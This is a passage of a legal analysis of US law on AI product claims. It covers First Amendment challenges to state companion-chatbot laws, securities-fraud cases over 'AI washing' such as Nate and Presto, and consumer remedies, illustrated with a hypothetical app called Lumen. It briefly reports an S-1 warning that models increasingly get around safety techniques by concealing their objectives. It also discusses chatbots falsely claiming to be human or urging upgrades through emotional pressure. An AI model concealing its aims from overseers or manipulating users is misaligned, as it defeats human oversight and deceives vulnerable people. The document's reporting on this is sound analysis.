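The main legal objection to these laws is based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. American courts give advertising less protection than other speech, so states can restrict it more easily. It isn't obvious whether a chatbot's remarks about itself are more like advertising or more like a poem, which has greater protection.

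A court would first have to decide whether the output is protected speech. In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia* said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, however. The case settled before any higher court considered the question.

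The Supreme Court came close to the question of whether AI output is protected speech in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts. A majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards. It expressly did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves moderation decisions to an AI tool.

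AI companies can argue that they make such choices, since they write detailed guidelines for their models' character and train the models to follow them. A company will find this argument harder to make if it also tells courts that it isn't responsible for what its chatbot said. Users' rights may decide the matter anyway. A government that banned chatbots from criticising the governor would clearly be restricting what people can read, whoever counts as the speaker, and a court will not want a rule that allows this.

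If a chatbot's output is protected speech, some of it may still be commercial speech, classically defined as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. A sonnet that a chatbot writes for a paying customer is not an advertisement just because the customer paid. "I'm a real person" is closer to one, because the company selling the product is making a claim about it that could keep a subscriber paying. "I'll be lonely unless you upgrade" is clearly commercial because it urges a purchase. A court could reasonably treat a chatbot's statements about itself as commercial, at least when the operator profits from the user believing them, without treating the rest of the conversation that way. No court appears to have adopted that distinction.

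### What the state must prove

For restrictions on commercial speech, courts use the test from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities:

1. The speech must concern lawful activity and not be misleading. If it fails this step, the state may ban it.
2. Otherwise, the state must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
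3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary.

A chatbot's claim to be human fails at the first step because it is false, as does a false claim to hold a licence. The state can't prove "I care about you" false, so that claim is at most potentially misleading. The Supreme Court held in *In re R.M.J.* (1982) that a state may not ban potentially misleading advertising outright if the information can be presented without deceiving anyone. That points towards requiring notices rather than banning such claims, at least for adults.

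If a court decided that the output was not commercial speech, the state would have a much harder time defending the law. Laws that restrict speech because of its content usually face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The First Amendment protects even some lies. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals, although several justices distinguished lies that cause a specific harm or gain the liar money.

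*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is the most worrying precedent for New York. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that games were protected speech and that children had a right to them, and it found that the studies California relied on showed at best a correlation with small effects. Klein's meta-analysis of human-like cues in chatbots also found a small average effect, though in controlled experiments.

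*Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026, also makes it harder to defend such laws as regulations of conduct rather than speech. Kaley Chiles, a Colorado counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning therapy that seeks to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts had treated the ban as a regulation of professional conduct that happened to involve speech. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the law discriminated by viewpoint as applied to talk therapy, and sent the case back for much stricter review.

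New York classifies the chatbot statements it forbids as "design features". After *Chiles*, that label is unlikely to help the state defend the law if its real objection is to the words. A challenger could also use the reasoning in *Chiles* to argue that the law discriminates by viewpoint. Whether machines have feelings is a live debate, and New York lets a chatbot tell a child that it has no emotions but penalises one that suggests it does. This argument doesn't work for "I am human", because nobody believes in good faith that a chatbot is human.

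Laws against AI therapy may be more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges than laws against chatbots claiming to be therapists. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), Illinois and Nevada regulate the use of AI in delivering licensed mental health services. A state that forbids supportive conversation unless a licensed person provides it will have to explain how its law differs from Colorado's restriction on Chiles's talk therapy. Its best answer is that the licensing rule applies regardless of the therapist's views.

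### Notices and the words "not human"

Courts are more lenient toward disclosure requirements that meet the standard in *Zauderer* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require an advertiser to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of its service, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

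A California law failed that test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). It required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. The law also required unlicensed clinics to disclose in their advertising that they were not licensed medical facilities. The Court struck down that requirement too, because California had shown only a hypothetical problem and the notice, in as many as 13 languages, could drown out a clinic's own message.

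The second half of *NIFLA* matters more for chatbots because "this facility is not licensed," like "this chatbot is not human," is a plain fact about the speaker. A state has to show a real risk that people are mistaken and keep the notice short. SB 243 fits well because its general notice applies only when a reasonable person would be misled. Washington's notice goes to everyone, including the many users who know they are talking to software, but a line of text every three hours is a light burden. The notice would interrupt a voice conversation more.

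The legislatures in California and Washington were wise to write "not human" in their chatbot laws, because that wording is factual and undisputed. "I am not a person" is true in law and in ordinary speech, but philosophers also use "person" for any being with a certain kind of mind or moral standing, and a company could object that the state was making it take a position on whether its chatbot is a person in that sense.

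"I am not conscious" is a much weaker candidate for a required disclosure. In the closest appellate ruling, from 2023, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held that California could not make sellers of the weedkiller glyphosate warn that it was known to cause cancer, because the scientific debate was unresolved. The court also rejected a version reporting that the Environmental Protection Agency disagreed, because it still gave more weight to one side. Whether machines are conscious is a harder question than whether glyphosate causes cancer, and there is no agreed test for it. A state could still argue that nearly everybody means "not conscious" when they call something a machine, that most specialists have thought it true of existing systems, and that *Zauderer* doesn't allow a few dissenters to block a useful warning.

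No state in the table requires chatbots to print that sentence. But New York's ban on deceiving minors about a chatbot's "non-sentient nature" assumes that chatbots are not sentient, and the safest way for a company to comply is to train its chatbot to deny being sentient whenever a child asks. The state could get nearly all the protection it wants by requiring the chatbot to tell the child that it is a computer program and cannot be a friend in the way people can.

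### How the laws may fare in court

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether any of the companion laws is constitutional. A challenge to New York's law would probably begin with its ban on personal opinions. If a teenager asks which of two essay drafts is better, the law forbids the chatbot from answering "I prefer the second", though that answer harms nobody. Several of the law's other terms are vague. In Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Gluck asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) made a similar complaint about Washington's bill before it passed.

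New York would reply that *Brown* concerned games whose players knew they were playing. A company has little claim to First Amendment protection for convincing a lonely 12-year-old that a program is alive and loves them, particularly if the belief sells subscriptions. The state can add that the law restricts only what the product conveys about itself and its relationship with the child, and leaves it free to discuss any subject. That is a strong argument for the bans on claiming to be human or alive. It does not support the ban on opinions, which also covers opinions on subjects unrelated to the chatbot, such as essays and football.

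*Moody* will make a complete victory difficult for the companies. The Court held in that case that someone challenging a whole law must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, and several of New York's twelve items, such as those on sexual material and encouraging suicide, are easier to defend. The statute also allows a court to strike out one part and keep the rest, so a court is more likely to shorten the list than to strike down all of it.

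In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography websites to verify users' ages, but it relied on the state's power to keep such material from children. Conversation with a chatbot is mostly speech that children have a right to, so the ruling gives New York and California only partial support for age checks on chatbots.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could replace all of these statutes, and the Trump administration wants it to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The President's order of December 2025, which also led to the FTC's proposal on accuracy, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for draft legislation to override many of those laws, but not state protections for children. The parts of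 the chatbot laws most at risk from the administration are therefore those that protect adults, such as Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the companion laws remain in force.

Several federal bills would regulate chatbots directly. By summer 2026, according to Gluck and Fryc, the House had passed the KIDS Act and two Senate bills had cleared committee. Zweifel-Keegan describes the KIDS Act's chatbot provisions as a federal standard with a disclosure rule, a break after three hours of continuous use, and mental health safeguards. How much state law the Act displaced would depend on its pre-emption clause. A federal minimum would leave New York free to forbid emotional claims, but a uniform national rule could override New York's list and leave children there with a reminder that they are talking to AI. None of these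 bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in January.

### Lumen talks to a teenager

The last section replaced sentence D with "Lumen asks about your day and remembers what you told it". That claim should be acceptable under advertising law. From 1 January 2027, however, New York will prohibit Lumen from remembering a 15-year-old's personal answers from earlier sessions. Asking about the user's day without a prompt may well be prohibited too, as an unsolicited emotional question.

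The law applies to Lumen even though it also answers legal questions, because the exception for research tools covers only those that cannot discuss anything else. Lumen's maker has to check users' ages or switch the feature off for everyone in the state. If it checks ages, it should add "for adults" to the advertised sentence in New York, since a teenager who subscribes because of the advertisement will get a version of Lumen that does neither of the things it promises.

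## Describing AI to investors

Laws on what a chatbot may say protect the people who talk to it. Sentence E of the Lumen advertisement, "Our own AI handles every case without human help", is aimed at investors, who may never open the app. A tenant who gets a correct answer about a deposit may not mind that an employee fixed it first, but an investor will care about the cost of that employee's work.

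Suppose Lumen handles 100,000 cases a month, earns $2 on each and pays $30,000 to run its model. If sentence E is true, the company keeps $170,000 of its $200,000 in revenue, a margin of 85%. If contractors correct 12,000 of those cases at $5 each, costs rise by $60,000 and the margin falls to 55%. The margin stays at about 55% no matter how many customers sign up, so an investor who believed sentence E has paid too much.

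### What an investor must prove

The main American rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942. It applies to any purchase or sale of a security, so it covers a startup's private fundraising as well as shares on an exchange. An investor who sues under it must prove five things:

1. **A false or misleading statement.** Half-truths count. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone does not, unless it makes something the company said misleading.
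2. **Materiality.** A reasonable investor would probably have thought that the truth significantly changed the "total mix" of available information.
3. **Scienter.** The speaker intended to deceive or was reckless. Since 1995 Congress has required investors to set out facts supporting a "strong inference" of this in the complaint, before they can demand the company's documents. The inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation.
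4. **Reliance.** The investor acted on the statement. For shares that trade in an efficient market, courts presume this, on the theory that the price reflects whatever the company has told the public.
5. **Loss.** The investor lost money because the statement was false, and not merely because the whole market fell.

The SEC need not prove reliance or loss when it sues under the rule. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges for wilful violations, but they must prove them beyond reasonable doubt.

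### Nate

The fullest test of these elements on an AI claim is the two cases against Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a shopping app that promised one-tap purchases on any website. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Saniger raised over $42 million between 2019 and 2022 by telling investors that AI placed the orders, when contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere entered them manually.

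In February 2020 an investor asked Saniger how often a person had to get involved. Saniger replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. The SEC alleges that workers were completing virtually every order by hand at the time. The reply came with conditions, including that the investor look at "the automation piece only", and a defence lawyer could argue that it described what the software could do, although the investor had asked about the failure rate "today".

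In its pitch for the next funding round, Nate claimed that its neural networks "understand HTML", the code for web pages, "and transact on websites in the same way consumers do". The SEC treated this as a claim about how advanced the technology was and how cheaply Nate could expand it, without asking whether a neural network can understand anything. It alleged that in June 2021 an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". When Nate did automate many orders that autumn, it used simple bots that worked only on sites someone had prepared them for. Saniger had warned in an earlier pitch that such bots crash whenever a shop changes its pages.

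The allegations that Saniger intended to deceive investors are unusually detailed. According to the SEC, he kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers could rush their orders. Prosecutors allege in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that Saniger also restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and called the figures a trade secret. They put the money raised at more than $40 million.

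Loss would also be fairly easy to show if the allegations are true. Nate could not raise its next round after a June 2022 news article cast doubt on its use of AI, and it dissolved in January 2023. Investors lost nearly all the money they had put in. Saniger had sold $3 million of his own shares to one of them in 2021.

Prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm note from June, calls this the first case over AI disclosures to head for trial rather than settlement. The SEC's civil case moved more slowly because the agency had to serve the papers in Spain.

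A trial would be useful, but the case is legally straightforward. If the government proves that Saniger knew the automation rate was near zero and told investors it was above 90%, few people will think a guilty verdict stretched the law of fraud. That verdict would give little guidance about a company whose software handles 88% of cases and whose founder rounds up.

### Rules that don't require intent

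Many exaggerated AI claims come from people who believed them, or never checked. Several other rules cover those.

| Rule | Who can use it | State of mind | Must the investor have relied on the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Investors, the SEC and prosecutors | Intent or recklessness | Yes if an investor sues, though courts often presume it |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) of the Securities Act | Mainly the SEC | Negligence is enough | No |
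| Section 11 of the Securities Act | People who bought shares issued under a false registration statement | None for the company | Usually no |
| Marketing Rule for investment advisers | The SEC | Negligence is enough | No |

#### Presto

Section 17(a)(2) forbids raising money through a false or misleading statement about a security. The SEC used it against Presto Automation, which sold Presto Voice, a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) sets out three faults, two of which closely match parts of sentence E.

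Presto described the system as "our technology" from November 2021 to September 2022, when another company owned and operated the speech recognition in every unit in commercial use. Presto then introduced its own version and told investors that it eliminated human order taking. But the software turned speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. A better version that Presto began testing in June 2023 still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

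Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. It counted only help from restaurant staff as intervention, so an order entered by a worker in Manila counted as automatic. In January 2023 one executive complained internally that Presto was quoting such figures to investors while the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Messages like that could support a charge of intent, but the SEC charged Presto under a provision that requires only negligence. It also charged the company with reporting violations and failing to maintain proper controls over its disclosures.

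Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid no penalty (Perera, 2025, *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*). By then Nasdaq had removed its shares from trading. The main lesson for other companies is to define their units. If Presto had defined non-intervention beside the figure, investors could have worked out what the number meant.

#### Public offerings

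A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement, which describes the business and its risks. Under Section 11, if the statement contains a material falsehood when it takes effect, buyers of the shares can sue the company even if everyone there believed the statement was true. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably, but the company cannot. The company can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall in price.

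In Section 11, Congress put the risk of honest mistakes in a registration statement on the company because buyers have little choice but to trust the document. A chief executive who unknowingly repeats an engineer's wrong accuracy figure for an AI product in a media interview has a defence under Rule 10b-5, but the company has no such defence under Section 11 if the figure also appeared in the registration statement.

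Prosecutors still consider intent. Kubient, an advertising technology firm, told investors in its public offering that its AI tool prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. According to Quinn Emanuel, the SEC alleged that no data supported the claim. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

#### Investment advisers

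The SEC's Marketing Rule forbids firms that manage other people's money to publish advertisements with untrue statements of material fact. The firms must also have a reasonable basis for believing that they could prove their factual claims if the SEC demanded it. This second requirement is the closest equivalent in securities law to the FTC's evidence rule.

In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced its first settlements over AI washing, with two advisers. Delphia had said that it used clients' collective data to make its AI smarter, so that it could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC found that Delphia didn't have the capabilities it described, and the firm paid $225,000. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". It paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

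The penalties were small, and courts can learn little from either settlement about when exaggeration becomes falsehood. The settlements did establish that advisers cannot use the term "AI" merely to make their services sound more appealing.

### Predictions, opinions and optimism

AI companies make more predictions than most companies. The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a public company's forward-looking statements from private suits if the company identifies them as forward-looking and includes meaningful warnings. Even without warnings, investors lose unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the prediction was false.

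"We expect Lumen to handle every case without human help by 2028" could qualify for the safe harbor for forward-looking statements. The accompanying warnings must be specific, such as a statement that the software still fails on disputes involving several tenants. "Results may differ" is not enough. The safe harbor does not cover a company's first public offering or companies whose shares are still private, which limits its use to young companies, though courts have long given some weight to specific warnings in other settings. It also does not limit enforcement by the SEC.

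Tense matters too. Saying that Lumen "handles" every case is a statement about the present, even in a paragraph full of plans.

Opinions get a different kind of protection. Omnicare, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The government later sued it over them. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable in three situations:

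- The speaker did not hold the opinion.
- The opinion contains a factual claim that is untrue, as in "we believe our product is the most accurate because we train it on court records", when the company has no court records.
- The company left out facts about how it formed the opinion, and a reasonable investor would have assumed something different. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

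AI companies are most likely to fall into the third situation. An investor who reads "we believe our model outperforms lawyers on contract review" will assume that somebody compared them. The Court did not require a company to list every fact that weighs against its view, so omitting one unfavourable benchmark among twenty would not usually make the opinion misleading, but omitting twenty unfavourable benchmarks when there were no favourable ones probably would. *Omnicare* concerned Section 11, though several appeals courts have applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

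Courts also dismiss investors' claims over vague corporate optimism, the equivalent of puffery in advertising. A statement such as "We are excited about our AI roadmap" is immaterial because no investor would value the company differently after reading it. Judges apply this idea rather freely because they assume investors can consult analysts and audited accounts. That assumption is sound for revenue but weaker for a model's abilities, since outside analysts often know little more than the company has published.

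### Shareholder suits over AI

Four private suits show how these doctrines sort AI claims in practice. Two got past a motion to dismiss.

Upstart, an online lender, used an AI model to decide who could borrow. It told investors that the model had a significant advantage over traditional credit scores and could respond dynamically to changes in the economy. When interest rates rose in 2022, Upstart reported disappointing results and its shares lost more than half their value in a day. In September 2023 a federal judge in Ohio let part of an investor lawsuit proceed. A claim that a model adjusts to the economy can be checked against lending records because it describes what the model does.

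Like the Presto case, the shareholder suit against Zillow, the property website, was about how much of the work people were doing. Zillow had a business that bought houses at prices suggested by an algorithm and resold them. Shareholders alleged that executives credited better results to lasting improvements in pricing and operations while employees were overriding the algorithm to make higher offers. Zillow closed the business in November 2021 with heavy losses. In 2022, a judge in Seattle allowed much of the case to proceed.

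Tesla's shareholders alleged that the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had overstated how well its self-driving technology worked and how soon full autonomy would arrive. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed their complaint in September 2024 but let them amend it. She found that some of the statements were predictions or too vague to support a claim, and that the shareholders had not adequately shown others to be false. A year later, a judge in California's licensing case found that the names of Tesla's features misled car buyers. The two results are compatible because investors are expected to know about Tesla's warnings that drivers must supervise the car, while car buyers may not know about them.

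Investors sued GitLab, which sells tools to programmers, alleging that it had exaggerated its new AI features and customers' demand for them. A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in August 2025. Disappointing sales do not prove that a feature failed to work as described, so investors who know only that sales were poor will struggle to plead fraud.

Shareholders who sued Apple in June 2025 alleged that it had no working prototype of a more capable Siri assistant when it announced one a year earlier. The $250 million consumer settlement over the same advertising doesn't help them much, because consumers could complain that the phone lacked what was advertised, whereas shareholders must show what executives knew. Their fraud claim would be much stronger if Apple announced a feature that nobody had got to work than if it missed a schedule it sincerely expected to meet.

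Investors are filing AI-related class actions more often. They filed 15 in the first half of 2026, out of 121 securities class actions in total, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026). They filed 16 in all of 2025. InvestmentNews' *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026) reports that the AI cases made up 13% of the main category of filings but nearly three-quarters of the alleged investor losses.

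Both figures need care. Cornerstone measures losses by the fall in a company's market value at the end of the period the suit covers, so a sharp fall at one very large company can dominate the total, and the figure is far above what investors will recover. Not every AI-related suit is about AI washing. CFO Dive (2026) reports that the largest group concerned AI development, followed by data centres and then hardware or infrastructure. A suit about the cost of a data centre can be a serious fraud case without raising any question about what a model can do.

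### The SEC since 2025

AI cases continued after the change of administration in January 2025. That February, the SEC created a unit whose remit includes AI fraud. Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) noted that the Saniger actions were the new administration's first AI washing cases and extended to private fundraising. In May 2026, the SEC sued a Texas man over a $12.3 million scheme that promised returns above 100% in as little as 21 days from AI trading bots, which the SEC says were fake (Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says* (2026)).

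Quinn Emanuel describes the enforcement director's approach as "back to basics", with a focus on fraud in offerings, accounts and disclosures. The cases fit that description because they involve software that did not exist or workers whom the company had hidden. The SEC has not pursued the harder, less clear-cut cases of flattering benchmarks and loosely defined rates. *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) calls for more aggressive enforcement.

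The other option is to standardise what companies disclose. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance under which companies would define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", describe how their boards oversee its use, and, where material, report how they are using it and with what effects. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, was unenthusiastic and warned against writing detailed disclosure requirements for every new development. Existing rules already require companies to disclose material facts. As of early December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have proposed a rule in response to the recommendation.

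Atkins has a point about detailed rules, since a definition of AI written in 2025 might fit badly by 2028. But the committee's first item could be more useful if the SEC applied it to measurements. Presto's investors understood the term "AI" but did not know that "non-intervention" did not count interventions by people outside the restaurant. A short rule could require companies to define any automation or accuracy rate they report, say who or what did the rest of the work, and keep the definition the same from quarter to quarter. This would have exposed the problem without writing a definition of any technology into the rule.

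### When AI developers file their own accounts

Until this year, most leading AI developers were private or belonged to much larger companies, so investors had little formal disclosure about the models themselves. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft filing in June but had not decided when to go public, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026).

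Claims about these companies' models now appear in documents covered by Section 11. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on 26 October, also carries the standard notice that the SEC has not ruled on its accuracy and that saying otherwise is a crime. An AI company therefore can't advertise that a regulator has checked its claims just because they appear in a filing.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in the risk section of Anthropic's S-1, against 15,600 in the filing for Meta's offering. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability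 to measure how well the models' aims match its own "may decline as a result". It said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

Some of these warnings are capability claims too. Anthropic warned that misaligned models could damage its systems because models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research. An investor may take that to mean the company needs fewer engineers. Anthropic needs evidence for the claim whether it is read as a warning or as a sign of lower costs, and logs of its code could provide some.

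Critics disagree about whether the filing is too alarming or too mild. Nolan calls it perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that it plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating problems with models' behaviour as ordinary engineering. Both can be right, because the filing is startling compared with Meta's but restrained compared with what Anthropic's leaders say. Nolan reports that chief executive Dario Amodei has estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

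If an investor sued because the risk section left out a number like that, the company could reply that Amodei gave the estimate in public, so it was already part of the total mix of information. A suit would be stronger if it relied on something the company knew and the public did not. In 2023 the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states let investors pursue a suit alleging that Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that a firm had done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and then dismissed it without a decision. On that reasoning, before a developer warns that "our ability to test our models may decline", it should ask its testers whether that has already happened.

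Consumers' lawyers can also compare filings with advertisements. Anthropic's description of Claude as trained to be safe is consistent with warning investors that safety training sometimes fails, because the description states an aim of the training. An advertisement promising that a model could not behave unsafely would be very hard to reconcile with such a warning.

### Sentence E in a private pitch

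Suppose Lumen's maker seeks $10 million from a venture capital fund and puts sentence E on a slide. The company licenses the model from a larger laboratory, and contractors correct 12% of cases.

The claim "every case without human help" is false because 12% of cases involve human help. "Our own AI" is misleading, as "our technology" was in Presto's case, because the maker licenses the model. It would not be misleading if the maker had changed the model so much that engineers would agree it had built something new. The first falsehood is material because the margin is 55% instead of 85%. The licence may also be material, since the supplier could raise its price.

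Scienter depends on who knew about the contractors. If the founder approves their invoices each month, a court will have little trouble inferring at least recklessness. If the sentence was true when an employee wrote the slide but the company later hired contractors, the founder has no good excuse for using it after seeing the first invoice. If the contractors work for the supplier, which never mentioned them, the founder may have been merely careless, in which case the fund's claim under Rule 10b-5 would fail, though the SEC could still allege negligence. The SEC faulted Presto for claiming that units running on its supplier's system eliminated human order taking when Presto lacked a detailed understanding of how that system worked.

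No public market sets the price here, so the fund must prove that it relied directly on the slide. An email asking "how often does a person step in?" would be excellent evidence, as it is in the Nate case. A fund that found the contractors' payroll among the company's documents and invested anyway would have serious difficulty proving reliance.

The fund must also show that the falsehood caused its loss. The link is clear if the company closes because the next investors discover the contractors and decline to invest. But if it closes because a rival offers the same service free, the loss comes from something that sentence E did not conceal.

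### Sentence E in a public offering

Suppose the company goes public, includes sentence E in its registration statement and sells 5 million shares at $20. A newspaper then reveals the contractors, and the shares are worth $12 when the buyers sue.

Under Section 11, the buyers have to show that the sentence was false and material when the registration statement took effect. They do not have to show that anyone lied or, ordinarily, that they read the sentence. Their starting claim is $8 a share, or $40 million if all of them still hold their shares. If the company proves that $3 of the fall came from a general drop in AI stocks, the claim falls to $25 million. The directors and banks may avoid paying if they checked the sentence properly, which would mean looking at a sample of case logs and the list of contractors, not just accepting the founder's assurance.

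Someone who buys shares later on the exchange can sue under Section 11 only if they can trace those shares to the offering, as the Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Tracing is often impossible when older shares are also trading. The buyer can sue under Rule 10b-5 instead, usually with the benefit of the presumption of reliance, but must then prove scienter.

The claim would still be misleading if reworded as an opinion. If a company wrote "We believe our AI handles every case without human help," investors would assume it had checked whether this was true, since it could do so. Presenting the claim as a prediction would be more honest, but the statutory protection for predictions does not cover initial public offerings.

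The company would do better to give the rate and define it: "Lumen runs on a model we license from another company. From July to September 2026 it completed 88% of cases without any human involvement, including by contractors or our suppliers' staff. Contractors corrected the rest, at a cost of about $180,000." An investor can calculate the margin from these figures and check next quarter whether the 88% has gone up.

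## Choosing who brings a case and what remedy to seek

Most readers of Lumen's advertisement will never own shares in the company. Suppose 50,000 of them subscribe at $20 a month because of sentence C, "98% accurate on legal questions", and a year later an outsider shows that the true figure is 94%. Together they have paid $12 million. No single legal route serves everyone affected. Some subscribers want refunds, a rival wants Lumen to stop using the sentence, and a few tenants mainly need to know, before their next hearing, that Lumen's answers are less reliable than they thought.

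### Six routes compared

| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | Speed | Money | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | The agency alone | The claim misleads, or the company lacked evidence for it | Seven to eleven months from suit to final settlement in two recent fraud cases | Often none for a first offence | It brings few cases |
| State attorney general | That official | Much the same, with variations by state | Months for a settlement, years for a trial | Refunds, and penalties from the first offence | Laws and budgets vary |
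| Class action | Buyers who lost money | Deception, a loss, and questions common to the whole group | Usually years | Damages or refunds | Arbitration clauses and small payments |
| Competitor's suit | A business whose sales or reputation suffered | The claim is false or misleading and harmed the business | Months for an early injunction, years for damages | The rival's losses or the advertiser's profits | Cost, and a countersuit over the rival's own boasts |
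| NAD | Competitors, members of the public and NAD itself | Little, because the advertiser must produce its support | 20 working days for a simple claim, months for others | None | The advertiser can refuse |
| Nonprofit suit | Public-interest groups, mainly in Washington, D.C. | The claim tends to mislead consumers | Usually years | Rarely more than a court order and legal fees | Few places allow it |

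The biggest practical difference is who has to produce the test results. The FTC and NAD can start by asking Lumen's maker for its evidence, but a subscriber who sues usually has to prove that 98% is wrong. In 2003 a California appeals court ruled against a nonprofit that wanted a maker of homeopathic remedies to prove its advertising claims, because under California law only public officials can demand that. If the advertisement refers to tests, a competitor can win by showing that those tests don't support the claim, without running better ones.

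The dispute over Apple's Siri advertising shows how much faster an NAD case can be than a lawsuit. NAD opened its case itself, had the wording changed while the phones were still new, and closed the case on 10 April 2025. Buyers asked a judge to approve their $250 million settlement in May 2026, and the judge did so in July (Miller, 2026, *Apple Siri settlement*). GadgetBond's *Apple Siri AI settlement could pay $61 per iPhone* (2026) says payments are expected in 2027, about three years after Apple announced the features.

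The money will also be shared very unevenly among owners. The Next Web puts the number of eligible owners at roughly 36 million, so an equal split of $250 million would give each about $7. At the estimated payment of at least $61 a device, the fund could cover no more than about 4.1 million devices, and fewer after lawyers' fees are deducted. Nearly nine in ten eligible owners would then receive no cash.

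Many AI subscribers cannot join a class action because their terms of service require them to take disputes to private arbitration individually, which few will do over $20 a month. The Supreme Court has enforced such clauses since 2011, and OpenAI added one to its terms for American users in 2023.

State attorneys general don't depend on those terms, and they can seek penalties the first time a company breaks the law. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 a violation. The state case closest to sentence C involved Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, and Texas alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. In a September 2024 settlement the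 company denied wrongdoing, paid nothing and agreed to explain how it defined and calculated such figures.

Nonprofit groups can be useful plaintiffs when the people affected don't complain. Someone who believes that Replika cares about them is unlikely to sue its maker, Luka. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property themselves, but the District of Columbia allows public-interest groups to sue on consumers' behalf. In 2021, its highest court let an animal welfare group challenge Hormel's "Natural Choice" advertising for meat even though the group had not been deceived by it. A group could try to challenge Replika's slogan, "The AI companion who cares", in the same way.

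### Why the FTC often cannot get money

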